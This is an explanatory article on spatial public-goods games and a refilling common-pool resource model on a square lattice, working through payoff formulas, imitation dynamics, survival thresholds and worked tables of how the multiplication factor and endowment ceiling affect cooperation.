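# Replenishing common-pool resources and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public-goods games

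## What are public-goods games, and how does space affect them?

A public-goods game is a mathematical model of a group whose members can each contribute to a shared fund that benefits everyone, whether or not they contribute. Biologists, economists and physicists use it to study how cooperation can last when each individual would do better by letting the others contribute. In the spatial version, players occupy fixed positions, interact only with those nearby, and tend to copy neighbours who earn more than they do. Some models replace the one-off fund with a common-pool resource, a stock that all the players draw down and some contribute to refilling. These models keep the neighbourhoods and imitation rule of the ordinary spatial game, whose results serve as their baseline.

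### Public goods and common-pool resources

Economists classify goods by whether they are rivalrous and excludable. A good is rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep people from using it. Food is both, while a public good is neither. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* is national defence, because protecting one resident takes nothing from another, and nobody could withhold the protection from a resident who had not paid. A common-pool resource is rivalrous, but it is hard to keep people from using it. Fish stocks are the usual example, since a fish caught by one boat is no longer available to the others.

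In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom (2009) recounted how she and Vincent Ostrom added common-pool resources to the existing classification of goods in 1977. They also replaced rivalry with "subtractability" and treated both subtractability and excludability as matters of degree. Forests, irrigation systems, groundwater basins and the atmosphere all count as common-pool resources. A good's category can change with technology and law. Radio broadcasts, for example, were once a public good, but encryption has since made it possible to exclude listeners. Where nobody can exclude people who don't contribute, both public goods and common-pool resources invite free riding, which means taking the benefit while leaving others to contribute.

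### The one-round game

In the ordinary public-goods game, G players form a group and choose simultaneously. A cooperator pays a cost c into the fund; a defector pays nothing. The rules multiply the total by a factor r, greater than 1, which represents the added value of joint effort, and then split the product equally among all G members. If the group contains n cooperators, the payoffs are:

- cooperator: r·n·c/G − c
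- defector: r·n·c/G

In a group of five with r = 3 and c = 1, the fund of 5 grows to 15 if everyone contributes. Each member receives 3, for a net gain of 2. If one member withholds, the remaining 4 units grow to 12 and everyone receives 2.4. The defector keeps all 2.4, while the four cooperators net 1.4 each. If nobody contributes, everybody gets nothing.

Withholding raised the defector's payoff from 2 to 2.4, and a member gains the same 0.4 by withholding however many others contribute. Each unit contributed returns r/G units to the contributor, here 0.6, and the rest of its value goes to the other members. As long as r is below G, members get back less from their own contribution than they put in. Every member therefore has a reason to defect, although all five would be better off if everyone contributed. Writers on these games often call this outcome the tragedy of the commons, after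 Garrett Hardin's argument about shared pastures.

When r exceeds G, a defector would earn more by contributing. It still earns exactly c more than the cooperators in its group, as it does for any value of r, because all members receive the same share. Hauert (2005), in *Public goods games*, calls this case by-product mutualism, in which selfish players invest for their own return and benefit their partners incidentally.

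### Evolution by imitation

Classical game theory works out what a rational player would choose. Evolutionary game theory gives each player a fixed strategy and follows which strategies spread as players copy one another. The usual imitation rule on lattices takes its formula, the Fermi function, from statistical physics, as Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013) explain in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*. A player x picks a random neighbour y and adopts y's strategy with probability

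W = 1 / (1 + exp[(P_x − P_y)/K])

where P_x and P_y are the two players' payoffs and K is the noise. If the payoffs are equal, the probability is one half. With K = 0.5, a player copies a neighbour who is ahead by 1 with probability 0.88, and one who is behind by 1 with probability 0.12. As K approaches zero, players always copy a better-off neighbour and never a worse-off one. At very large K they toss a coin. The noise represents misjudged payoffs and plain mistakes, and its size matters only in relation to the stakes: Flores, Vainstein and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, show that doubling every contribution has the same effect as halving K.

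In a well-mixed population, one in which anyone may meet anyone, imitation eliminates cooperators whenever r is below G. Chance alone forms the groups, so cooperators and defectors meet the same number of cooperating partners on average. Call that number m. A cooperator then earns r(m + 1)c/G − c and a defector earns r·m·c/G, a difference of c(r/G − 1). In the example with r = 3 that is −0.4. The replicator equation, which makes a strategy grow in proportion to its payoff advantage, describes the share x of cooperators:

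dx/dt = x(1 − x)·c(r/G − 1)

The right-hand side is negative for every mixture of the two strategies, so even a population that starts with 99% cooperators ends with none. This result depends on each contribution adding the same amount to the fund. Perc and colleagues note that if each additional contribution adds less than the one before, a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors can exist even without spatial structure.

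*Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) puts the threshold for cooperation in the ordinary linear game at r = G, with everyone defecting below it and everyone cooperating above it. This threshold assumes that the two players who compare payoffs come from separately formed groups. *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* (Takiguchi and Nemoto, 2026) instead places both players in the same group, where the defector always earns c more than the cooperator, so cooperators die out in a well-mixed population at any value of r.

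### A lattice of overlapping groups

The standard spatial model puts one player on every site of an L × L square grid, with opposite edges joined so that no player sits on a boundary. Each player forms a group of five with its four nearest neighbours and also belongs to the four groups centred on those neighbours. It therefore plays five games, using the same strategy in all of them, and adds up the results. A cooperator contributes c to each game, or 5c in total.

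A simulation usually begins with cooperators and defectors scattered at random in equal numbers. The program picks a player and one of its neighbours, computes both total payoffs, and applies the imitation rule. One Monte Carlo step consists of L² such comparisons, so each player gets one chance on average to change or pass on a strategy. Researchers run the model for thousands or millions of steps, until the share of cooperators settles.

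*Cooperation in regular lattices* (Flores, Amaral and colleagues, 2022) gives a shortcut for adding up a player's payoff from its five overlapping games. The payoff depends on thirteen sites, each weighted by how many of the five games its occupant takes part in. The player itself has weight 5, each of its four nearest and four diagonal neighbours has weight 2, and each of the four players two steps away in a straight line has weight 1. If S is the sum of the cooperators' weights, the player's payoff is r·c·S/5, minus 5c if it cooperates.

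A lone cooperator among defectors has a score of 5, all from its own contributions, so with c = 1 it earns r − 5, a loss whenever r is below 5. The defectors next to it score 2 and contribute nothing, so the cooperator soon disappears.

In the next arrangement, cooperators fill the western half of the plain and defectors fill the eastern half, with a straight north–south frontier between them. A cooperator on the frontier has cooperators to its north, south and west, and more beyond them. Its score is 18. The defector facing it scores only 7, because most of the sites around it contribute nothing. The difference of 11 gives the cooperator an extra 11r/5. Since it contributes 5, it does better than the defector when r exceeds 25/11, or about 2.27. The cooperator contributes as much as before, but it now benefits from many other contributors, while the defector benefits from few.

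Frontiers in a simulation are seldom straight. Suppose this one has a step, so that south of a certain row the cooperators' territory ends one column further west. The cooperator at the corner has defectors to its east and south, and its score drops to 15. The defector immediately south of it has cooperators to its north and west, and scores 10. This gap of 5 offsets the cooperator's costs only if r is above 5. The table gives the payoffs in each arrangement for c = 1 and two values of r.

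| Arrangement | r = 3: cooperator | r = 3: adjacent defector | r = 4: cooperator | r = 4: adjacent defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cooperator among defectors | −2 | 1.2 | −1 | 1.6 |
| Straight frontier | 5.8 | 4.2 | 9.4 | 5.6 |
| Corner of a step | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| One defector among cooperators | 8.8 | 12 | 13.4 | 16 |

At r = 3, cooperators lead by 1.6 along the straight stretches and trail by 2 at the corners. At r = 4, they lead by 3.8 along the straight stretches and trail by only 1 at the corners. Whether a whole population of cooperators survives depends on how often each arrangement occurs, which is not simple to calculate. Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games*, estimated the threshold from the step alone. For ordinary cooperators their formula gives r = G, which is too high. In their simulations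 with K = 0.5, cooperators died out only when r was 3.748 or lower.

Defectors are hard to remove because a single defector surrounded by cooperators draws on contributions in all five of its games and out-earns everyone nearby (last row of the table). Since cooperators do best when clustered and defectors when spread thinly, the two can coexist indefinitely, which never happens in the well-mixed game.

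Clusters of cooperators also need a minimum size to survive. Flores and colleagues placed a single group of cooperators among defectors, with r = 4 and almost no noise, and ran the simulation 1,000 times for each starting size. Groups of three or fewer always died out. Larger groups were generally more likely to survive, up to a full block of nine, after which extra members made little difference. Whenever cooperators survived, they eventually occupied about 54% of the lattice, roughly the same share as from a random half-and-half start. Cooperation failed from a random start with only 10% cooperators, because clusters large enough to spread were too unlikely to form.

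### Survival thresholds and noise

On the square lattice, with groups of five and K = 0.5, cooperators survive only above r = 3.74 and eliminate defectors only above r = 5.49. Szolnoki and Perc (2010) use these published thresholds as benchmarks in *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game*. Between the two thresholds, both strategies coexist, and the share of cooperators rises continuously from 0 to 1. *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc, 2011) uses two close values on either side of the lower threshold, r = 3.5, where cooperators die out unaided, and r = 3.8, where they just survive.

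The well-mixed threshold of 5 lies between these two numbers. Space lets cooperators survive between 3.74 and 5, where random mixing would wipe them out. It also lets some defectors survive between 5 and 5.49, where random mixing would leave only cooperators. The lower threshold has attracted the most attention because it means that neighbourhoods alone can sustain contributions that return less to the contributor than the amount contributed.

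The threshold for cooperators to survive depends on the noise level, K. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, mapped this dependence on lattices of 400 to 1,600 sites a side, for games between pairs of neighbours (G = 2) and in groups of five. Their phase diagrams plot K against r/G and show where only defectors survive, where both strategies coexist, and where only cooperators survive. For pairs, cooperators survive most easily at an intermediate noise level, and the lattice gives them no advantage at either extreme, where the threshold returns to r = G. For groups of five, the survival threshold keeps falling as the noise falls, so cooperators do best when players rarely err. At every noise level, groups of five sustain some cooperation at a lower r/G than pairs do, although they need a slightly higher r/G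 to eliminate defectors.

Szolnoki and colleagues attribute the difference to indirect links. Diagonal players are not neighbours and never copy each other, but they belong to two of the same groups, so each one's contribution affects the other's income. Larger groups therefore link players who are not connected on the lattice. The triangular lattice supports this explanation, because its neighbours already form closed triangles and the intermediate optimum is absent there even when players interact in pairs.

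Flores and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the game, in which each player on the square lattice collects only from the group centred on itself. Removing the diagonal ties in this way restored the intermediate optimum. Cooperators did best at K/c of about 0.25, and even there they needed r of about 4.3. Thresholds from the one-group and five-group versions are therefore not interchangeable, even though both versions have groups of five on the same grid.

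Nearly all of these figures come from simulation, and nobody has derived 3.74 exactly. Takiguchi and Nemoto calculated some boundaries for a random network in which each player has four neighbours and collects from one group. When noise is very high, payoffs hardly influence who copies whom, and the boundary is r = 5, the same as the group size. With no noise, cooperators survive above r = 2.5. This network is connected differently from the square lattice, so 2.5 should not be read as a correction to 3.74. The result does confirm that cooperation below r = G needs no special rule beyond local interaction and imitation.

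### A good that does not last

In all of these versions, the fund exists for a single round. Players contribute, the total is multiplied and divided among them, and everyone consumes their share at once. The next round begins with an empty fund, and only the players' strategies carry over.

The ordinary public-goods game reasonably represents a benefit that people must produce afresh each time. It fits a fishery or an aquifer less well, because what users take this year reduces what is available next year, and what they restore may last long after they stop contributing. The game also splits the benefit equally, so no player can take more than its share or leave anything behind. A model of a common-pool resource must also track the amount in the stock, which withdrawals lower and contributions raise from one round to the next.

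## How does a game with a pool that players drain and refill work?

*Excessive abundance of common resources deters social responsibility* (Chen and Perc, 2014) gives each group in the spatial public-goods game its own resource pool. Whatever the members leave in the pool carries over to the next round. The lattice, the starting mix of strategies and the imitation rule, with K = 0.5, are the same as in the ordinary game. Competition for sugar among yeast cells inspired the model, but Chen and Perc intended it as a minimal proof of principle, not a description of yeast or any other particular system.

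### One round, step by step

Before the first round, every group's pool holds the same initial stock, so R_i(0) = R. Each round begins with the members of each group drawing their endowments. The endowment depends on whether the pool holds enough to give all G members the ceiling, b:

- full pool, R_i(t) ≥ Gb: each member receives b
- scarce pool, R_i(t) < Gb: each member receives R_i(t)/G

The ceiling reflects the idea that an individual needs only so much, however plentiful the resource. Chen and Perc describe it as the simplest way to represent income that brings no further benefit above a certain amount. A gradual levelling-off would be more realistic, but they expected it to change only the parameter values at which cooperation does best, not the overall pattern.

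Each cooperator then pays c into each of its five pools, while defectors pay nothing. A player's payoff from one pool is therefore:

- cooperator: endowment − c
- defector: endowment

A player's total is again the sum over its five pools.

The contributions come too late to raise anyone's income in the same round. They go into the stock for the next one, and each unit paid adds α units. If a group has n cooperators, its pool changes as follows:

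R_i(t+1) = R_i(t) + α·n·c − (the sum of the members' endowments)

The multiplication factor α has the same role as r in the ordinary game. Chen and Perc set c = 1 throughout, which leaves α, b and R to vary.

At the end of each round, every player gets a chance to copy a neighbour, so strategies can change as fast as stocks do. Players compare only their payoffs from the current round. A player who copies a neighbour stays in place and keeps its own five pools, so a defector that copies a prosperous cooperator starts contributing without gaining access to the cooperator's pools.

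### Scarce and full pools

Substituting the endowments into the update equation shows that a pool behaves in two quite different ways. Chen and Perc do not write this step out, but it follows directly from their equations. Members of a scarce pool take everything in it, so the next round's stock consists entirely of new contributions. Members of a full pool take Gb and leave the rest:

- after a round with a scarce pool: R_i(t+1) = α·n·c
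- after a round with a full pool: R_i(t+1) = R_i(t) − Gb + α·n·c

The amount in a scarce pool therefore doesn't affect how much the pool will hold in the next round. With b = 10, for example, a pool of 49 units and an empty pool will hold the same amount in the next round if their groups have the same number of cooperators. If the pool is still scarce, each member's next endowment will be α·n·c/G, and a cooperator will keep α·n·c/G − c. These are the payoffs of the ordinary public-goods game, with α in place of r.

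The match is exact only while the group's composition stays the same, because endowments lag one round behind contributions. Suppose α = 10 and a group of five has three cooperators. Its pool settles at 30 units, and each member receives 6, of which cooperators keep 5. If one cooperator then defects, it still receives 6 in that round and keeps all of it. In the next round the pool holds only 20 units and the endowment falls to 4, less than the 5 the player kept as a cooperator. In the ordinary game with r = 10, its income would have fallen to 4 immediately. The lag gives a player who stops contributing one round of extra income, even when α is so high that each unit contributed eventually returns two units to the contributor.

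When the pool is full, everyone receives b in that round, regardless of the number of cooperators. Contributions affect only the reserve, which changes by α·n·c − Gb each round. If there are fewer cooperators than the break-even number, Gb/(αc) rounded up, the reserve falls until the pool becomes scarce. The pool stays full with at least that many cooperators, and even an empty pool is full again after one round.

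Chen and Perc illustrated their results with α = 1, 10 and 20, using b = 10. At α = 1, five cooperators replace only 5 of the 50 units that the group draws from a full pool, so no group can keep its pool full. At α = 10, all five members must cooperate to keep it full. At α = 20, three cooperators are enough, because they add 60 units a round while the group draws 50, and the reserve grows by 10. The two defectors in such a group each receive the maximum of 10 units every round as long as the three cooperators keep contributing.

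When α is at most b/c, a fully cooperative group replaces no more than it consumes, and no pool can grow beyond Gb. Once a pool falls below Gb, the ceiling no longer matters, and from then on the group plays the ordinary game with a lag. When α is greater than b/c, groups with enough cooperators can accumulate a reserve, which the ordinary game does not allow.

### Working through the rounds by hand

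This example uses G = 5, b = 10, c = 1 and α = 10, so a pool is full if it holds at least 50 units. The table shows the stock at the start of selected rounds for groups whose composition never changes, with each member's endowment in parentheses.

| Round | R = 50: five cooperators | R = 50: three cooperators | R = 50: no cooperators | R = 200: five cooperators | R = 200: three cooperators | R = 200: no cooperators |
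|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 (10) | 50 (10) | 50 (10) | 200 (10) | 200 (10) | 200 (10) |
| 2 | 50 (10) | 30 (6) | 0 (0) | 200 (10) | 180 (10) | 150 (10) |
| 3 | 50 (10) | 30 (6) | 0 (0) | 200 (10) | 160 (10) | 100 (10) |
| 4 | 50 (10) | 30 (6) | 0 (0) | 200 (10) | 140 (10) | 50 (10) |
| 5 | 50 (10) | 30 (6) | 0 (0) | 200 (10) | 120 (10) | 0 (0) |
| 8 | 50 (10) | 30 (6) | 0 (0) | 200 (10) | 60 (10) | 0 (0) |
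| 9 | 50 (10) | 30 (6) | 0 (0) | 200 (10) | 40 (8) | 0 (0) |
| 10 | 50 (10) | 30 (6) | 0 (0) | 200 (10) | 30 (6) | 0 (0) |

Five cooperators add 50 units in each round and draw 50, so their stock stays at its starting level. Each cooperator nets 9 a round with either the smaller or the larger pool. The larger pool's additional 150 units benefit no one because the ceiling prevents members from drawing on them.

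Three cooperators add only 30 units. If the pool starts at 50, it drops to 30 after one round and stays there, giving cooperators 5 and defectors 6. If it starts at 200, it loses 20 units a round, and everyone receives the full 10 for eight rounds. The endowment then falls to 8 and finally to 6, so the larger initial stock delays the decline but doesn't change the final level.

A group of defectors uses up its stock without refilling it. A stock of 50 units lasts one round and a stock of 200 lasts four. Until it runs out, each defector earns 10 per round, while each member of a fully cooperative group earns 9. After that, the defectors earn 0 and the cooperators still earn 9. Cooperators therefore start to earn more than defectors in the second round if the stock begins at 50, and in the fifth if it begins at 200.

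For other values, a pool that starts full and has too few cooperators gives members the full benefit for 1 + (R − Gb)/(Gb − α·n·c) rounds, rounded down. A fourth cooperator in the group that starts with three cooperators and 200 units would extend this period from eight rounds to sixteen. But nobody's income from this pool would change until the ninth round, when members would receive 10 units instead of 8. By then the fourth cooperator would already have contributed 8 units.

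### How a cooperator can earn more than a defector

All members of a group receive the same endowment from its pool, so a defector earns c more from that pool than a cooperator does, as in the ordinary game. This holds whether the pool is scarce or full, for any number of cooperators and any value of α. A cooperator can earn more in total only if its other pools hold more than the defector's other pools.

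On the square lattice, two neighbours share the two pools centred on them, and each also belongs to three pools that the other does not. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gives up 5c in total, so it comes out ahead only if its three separate pools provide over 5c more than the defector's three. They can provide at most 3b more, when the cooperator's three are full and the defector's are empty. The cooperator's lead is therefore at most 3b − 5c, which is 25 when b = 10 and c = 1. If b were below 5c/3, no cooperator could earn more than a neighbouring defector.

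All pools contain the same amount in the first round, so every cooperator earns 5 less than every defector. With K = 0.5, a cooperator that compares itself with a defector copies it with probability 0.99995, whereas a defector copies a cooperator about once in 22,000 comparisons. In a random half-and-half population, roughly half the cooperators compare themselves with a defector, so the share of cooperators falls from one half to about one quarter after the first round, whatever the values of α, b and R.

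From the second round on, the pools can differ. The next table gives total payoffs in the second round if nobody changes strategy after the first. The four arrangements of players are the same as in the previous section, with R = 50 and α = 10.

| Arrangement | Cooperator | Adjacent defector |
|---|---|---|
| One cooperator among defectors | 5 | 4 |
| Straight frontier | 31 | 14 |
| Corner of a step | 25 | 20 |
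| One defector among cooperators | 41 | 40 |

Along the straight frontier, the two players share a pool of 40 units and a pool of 10, which give each of them endowments of 8 and 2. The cooperator's other three pools, which lie mostly on its own side, hold 50, 40 and 40 units and give it 26 in total. The defector's other three hold 10, 10 and 0 and give it 4. The cooperator receives 22 more than the defector and is still 17 ahead after making its contributions.

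Cooperators earn more than defectors in all four arrangements, though by only 1 in the first and last. The payoffs are those of the ordinary game with r = 10, well above the threshold of about 5.5 at which cooperators eliminate defectors on this lattice. But with R = 200, every pool still contains at least 150 units in the second round, so each cooperator earns 45 and each defector 50 in every arrangement. Belonging to better-stocked pools gives cooperators no advantage while all the pools are full.

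### What the equations leave out

The resource in this model does not regrow by itself. If a group has no cooperators, its stock can only fall, and an empty pool stays empty until a member starts contributing. Fish and forests can recover without anyone replenishing them, and *Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game* (Chen and Szolnoki, 2018) models this recovery with a growth rate and a maximum stock. The 2014 model has no maximum stock. With α = 20 and b = 10, a fully cooperative group adds 50 units to its reserve every round, indefinitely, and none of it spoils. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) instead caps each pool at a size that depends on the number and proportion of cooperators in the group.

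The equations also don't match the description in the paper's abstract, which presents the model as a collective-risk social dilemma, a game in which a group must reach a target or risk losing its members' money. In the original experiment, which *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes, six people received €40 each and had ten rounds to collect €120 between them. If they succeeded, they kept whatever they had not contributed. If they failed, they lost it with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the version.

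The usual mathematical form of the collective-risk dilemma has a threshold number of cooperators and a probability of loss. In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026), every player starts with an endowment b, and cooperators contribute c. If the number of cooperators reaches the threshold, a defector keeps b. Otherwise, the defector's expected payoff is b multiplied by the probability of avoiding the loss. A cooperator's payoff is lower by c in either case, so the advantage of defecting within a group is the same as in the pool model.

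Chen and Perc had already studied a game of this kind on the square lattice with Attila Szolnoki, in *Averting group failures in collective-risk social dilemmas* (2012). In that game, the risk of losing everything depended on how far a group fell short of its target. At a moderate feedback setting, a group with a target of three contributions faced a risk of about 46% if it collected two and about 91% if it collected none. All players received a new endowment before every round, regardless of earlier outcomes.

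The 2014 model has no target and no rule by which a group loses its endowments. The closest equivalent to a target is the break-even number of cooperators, but falling short of it has a milder and more predictable effect. In the worked example, keeping the pool full takes five cooperators, and a group with only three still receives 6 per member instead of 10. In a collective-risk game with a target of five, the same group would risk losing everything. Results from the pool model are therefore weak evidence of how people respond to an all-or-nothing threat.

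The abstract also mentions a feedback between the stock and the cooperators' contributions, and the introduction assumes that cooperators give less when resources are scarce and more when they are plentiful. But in the methods section of the Chen and Perc paper, each cooperator gives "a fixed amount c", whatever the stock. The stock can therefore affect the total contributed only by changing payoffs, and through them the number of cooperators.

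A fixed payment takes a larger share of a cooperator's income when the pool is low. With α = 10, a cooperator pays one tenth of its endowment from a full pool, one sixth in a group with three cooperators, and half if it is the only cooperator. The equations also allow players to pay more than they receive. With α = 1, a lone cooperator receives 0.2 from a scarce pool that it has been refilling and pays 1, for a payoff of −0.8.

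Other models do make contributions depend on wealth. In the game of Oin and colleagues, players accumulate their own resources. Cooperators contribute a minimum of one unit to each of their pools, plus a fixed fraction of whatever they hold beyond that minimum. Players who hold less than the minimum cannot cooperate. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperator driven oscillation in a time-delayed feedback-evolving game*, compared fixed and proportional contributions in a well-mixed population with a regrowing resource and fines for defectors. A delay before contributions reached the resource had no lasting effect if contributions were fixed. If they were proportional to endowments, a long enough delay could make cooperation and the resource rise and fall in endless cycles.

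The choice would matter in the lattice model too. If each cooperator gave one tenth of its endowment instead of 1 unit, with all other values as in the worked example, five cooperators could still keep a pool at 50 units. Three could not keep theirs at 30, because each smaller endowment would lead to a smaller contribution, and the stock would fall from 50 to 30, then to 18, 10.8 and on towards zero. An empty pool would stay empty because cooperators would have no endowment to give from, whereas under the published equations a single cooperator brings it back to 10 units in one round.

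## How does the multiplication factor decide whether cooperators persist?

In the ordinary game on the square lattice, a higher multiplication factor only helps cooperators, who survive above r = 3.74 and eliminate the defectors above r = 5.49. For the refilling game, Chen and Perc varied α and the initial stock at endowment ceilings of 5, 10 and 20, and averaged the final share of cooperators over 100 random starts. Cooperators persisted only at intermediate values of α. When α was too low, the pools emptied, and when it was too high, defectors took over while the pools were still rich. A higher ceiling widened the range in which cooperators persisted.

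The middle of that range is not sensitive to noise. With b = 10 and a suitable α, everyone ended up cooperating at every noise level from K = 0.01 to K = 100. At a slightly lower α, full cooperation lasted only up to K = 5, above which the share of cooperators fell steeply to zero. Larger populations took longer to settle but reached the same final mixture.

### Three histories at b = 10 and R = 50

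Chen and Perc illustrate the pattern with snapshots of the lattice at α = 1, 10 and 20. They colour each player by its strategy and by the state of the pool centred on it. Every pool starts full, at 50 units.

At α = 1, no pool can hold more than 5 units after the first round, because five cooperators add only 1 unit each. A cooperator deep inside a cluster then draws 1 unit from each of its five pools and contributes 1 to each, for a net payoff of 0. All other cooperators earn less than 0, while no defector does. The snapshots show cooperators dwindling to a few individuals, with small islands of defectors drawing on the cooperators' contributions. Eventually only defectors with empty pools are left.

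At α = 10, cooperators come to dominate. Cooperators inside a cluster keep their pools full, while those along its edge have scarce pools. Defectors next to the cluster also have scarce pools, and those further out have empty ones. The straight frontier worked out earlier has the same bands, with 40 units in the pools of cooperators at the edge, 10 in the pools of the defectors facing them and none in the pools of defectors further back. After the first round, no defector can be at the centre of a full pool, because even four cooperating neighbours replace only 40 of the 50 units that a group draws from it.

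At α = 20, three contributors are enough to keep a pool full, so a defector with three or four cooperating neighbours can stay rich. In the snapshots, such defectors spread even into well-stocked clusters, and the strip of poorer cooperators breaks up into scattered individuals. The population settles into a mixture of both strategies, with more defectors than cooperators and both rich and poor pools. Chen and Perc report that at still higher values of α, defectors take over completely and the stock runs out, as it does at α = 1, although here the defectors are rich for a time before the collapse.

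Chen and Perc call the strip of poorer cooperators a shield that protects the rich ones behind it, but the payoffs suggest a different explanation. The next table shows how much more a cooperator earns than an adjacent defector in the four arrangements used earlier, once the pools have adjusted and if nobody changes strategy. A negative number means that the defector earns more.

| Arrangement | α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 20 | α = 50 |
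|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cooperator among defectors | −4.4 | 1 | 7 | 25 |
| Straight frontier | −2.8 | 17 | 17 | 5 |
| Corner of a step | −4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One defector among cooperators | −4.4 | 1 | −5 | −5 |

Along a straight frontier, a cooperator earns 17 more than a defector at both α = 10 and α = 20, although the edge pools are scarce at α = 10 and full at α = 20. The strip of scarce pools therefore does not increase the cooperators' lead. It indicates that one defector is enough to push a pool below the full level, which matters most inside the cooperators' territory. At α = 10, a lone defector there earns slightly less than its neighbours. At α = 20, all the pools around it stay full, so it earns 50 and each neighbouring cooperator earns 45.

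With K = 0.5, a lead of 5 makes copying almost certain. Each of the four neighbours picks the lone defector for comparison a quarter of the time, so on average about one of them becomes a defector in the next round. At α = 10, where the defector trails by 1, that average is about 0.12, and the defector itself switches to cooperation with probability 0.88.

### How many cooperators keep a pool full

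The break-even number is Gb/(αc), rounded up. With b = 10, it is 5 at α = 10, 3 at α = 20, 2 at α = 25 and 1 at α = 50. The table below lists the lowest α at which each number of cooperators is enough to keep a pool full, for the three ceilings Chen and Perc simulated. The last column gives the share of groups with at least that many cooperators when half the players, chosen at random, cooperate.

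| Cooperators in the group | b = 5 | b = 10 | b = 20 | Share of random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3% |
| 4 | 6.25 | 12.5 | 25 | 19% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 50% |
| 2 | 12.5 | 25 | 50 | 81% |
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 97% |

If every pool starts exactly full, as in the snapshots, the last column also gives the share of pools that are full in the second round. Only 3% are full at α = 10, compared with half at α = 20 and almost all at α = 50. When more pools are full, cooperators gain less from belonging to better-stocked ones.

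The table helps to explain why a higher ceiling favours cooperation. Doubling b doubles every value of α in its column. At α = 20, a group needs two cooperators to fill its pool if b = 5, three if b = 10, and all five if b = 20. A group can therefore include up to three defectors and still fill its pool at b = 5, while a single defector would leave it short at b = 20.

The ceiling should matter much less at the lower end of the range. As long as α is no higher than b/c, groups whose pools have become scarce play the ordinary game with a delay whatever the ceiling, so cooperators should begin to survive at roughly the same α. The α at which defectors can stay rich, however, rises with b. Together, these effects would produce the widening that Chen and Perc describe, but their text gives no cut-off values for α, so the agreement is only in direction.

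The ordinary threshold of 3.74 is at best a rough guide to where the range begins. In the refilling game, all players can switch strategy after every round, before the pools have responded to the last change. Chen and Perc tested slower switching with b = 10 and an initial stock of 10. At a relatively low α, everyone ended up cooperating if each player had less than a 70% chance of reconsidering its strategy in a round. Above 70%, cooperation declined quickly. At slightly higher values of α, the speed of switching made no difference.

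### What a contribution returns to its giver

The break-even number is also the threshold above which players get back more from their own contribution than they put in. Chen and Perc do not calculate this return, but it follows from their equations. If a pool is scarce and remains so in the next round, a contributor gets back α/5 for each unit contributed, as in the ordinary game but a round later. The return therefore exceeds the contribution only when α is above 5.

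A contribution to a pool that will be full anyway returns nothing in the next round. It goes into the reserve and benefits the giver only if the reserve later runs out while the giver still belongs to the group. In a group with b = 10, α = 20 and no reserve, the first cooperator raises everyone's next endowment from 0 to 4, the second raises it to 8, and the third raises it only to 10, because of the ceiling. A fourth or fifth cooperator contributes one unit without raising anyone's endowment. At α = 50, the first cooperator fills the pool alone, and any further contribution adds nothing to the next endowment.

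A very high α thus restores the dilemma that a moderately high α removes. At moderately high α, contributing is in each member's own interest even when all the others contribute. With c = 1, the fifth cooperator in a group without a reserve raises the endowment from 4α/5 to α, or to b if α exceeds b. This increase is worth more than the unit contributed only if α is above 5 and below 5(b − 1)/4. The upper limit is 11.25 for b = 10 and 23.75 for b = 20. For b = 5 it is 5, so no value of α satisfies both conditions. These limits show, independently of the simulations, why a low ceiling leaves so little room for cooperation, but they are not the boundaries of survival on the lattice, where clusters can keep cooperators alive even when individual returns are too low.

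Players in the model only copy neighbours who earn more. They do not calculate the return on a contribution, but it still affects whom they copy. A cooperator next to a lone defector belongs to three pools that the defector does not share. Each has five cooperators, while the defector's pools have four, so the cooperator's endowment from each of the three is higher by the return on a fifth contribution. At α = 10 the return is 2, so the cooperator receives 6 more from the three pools. It contributes 5 units in total, which leaves it ahead of the defector by 1. At α = 20 the return is 0, and the cooperator trails by 5.

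Returns also shrink in some other public-goods games. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues, 2026) analyses one in which each contribution adds a fixed fraction of what the previous one added. If a single group of five plays once and the fraction is one half, the paper's formulas imply that universal defection stops being an equilibrium once the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds 5, but universal cooperation becomes one only above 80. Between those values, a player gains by contributing if nobody else does and by withholding if everyone else contributes. The hard ceiling in the refilling game is more abrupt, because returns stay constant up to the full level and then drop to zero.

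### Why the ceiling alone does not eliminate cooperators

Low returns in full pools explain why defectors multiply at high α, but not why cooperators disappear altogether. If defectors became common enough to empty most pools, the few remaining cooperators would earn more than their neighbours, and cooperation should recover. At α = 50, for example, a lone cooperator keeps all five of its pools full and earns 45, while an adjacent defector shares only two of those pools and earns 20.

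A game without a stock helps separate the effect of the ceiling from that of the reserve. In *Impact of critical mass on the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2010), every member of a group receives a fixed benefit if the number of cooperators reaches a threshold, and nothing otherwise. Cooperators beyond the threshold add nothing, just as they add nothing to income from a full pool. The lattice, the group size of five and the noise level are the same as in the refilling game. With a threshold of one cooperator, some cooperators survived even at very low multiplication factors, where the ordinary game leaves only defectors. They stayed scattered because they gained little from cooperating neighbours, and defectors remained the majority.

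If unspent units vanished at the end of every round, the refilling game at α = 50 and b = 10 would have the same structure, apart from the delay between contributing and benefiting, and one would expect a mixture of the two strategies. But unspent units carry over, so defectors can draw on past contributions after the contributors have gone. At α = 20, the pool of a fully cooperative group grows from 50 units to 550 in ten rounds. If all five members then became defectors, each would receive the full endowment for another eleven rounds.

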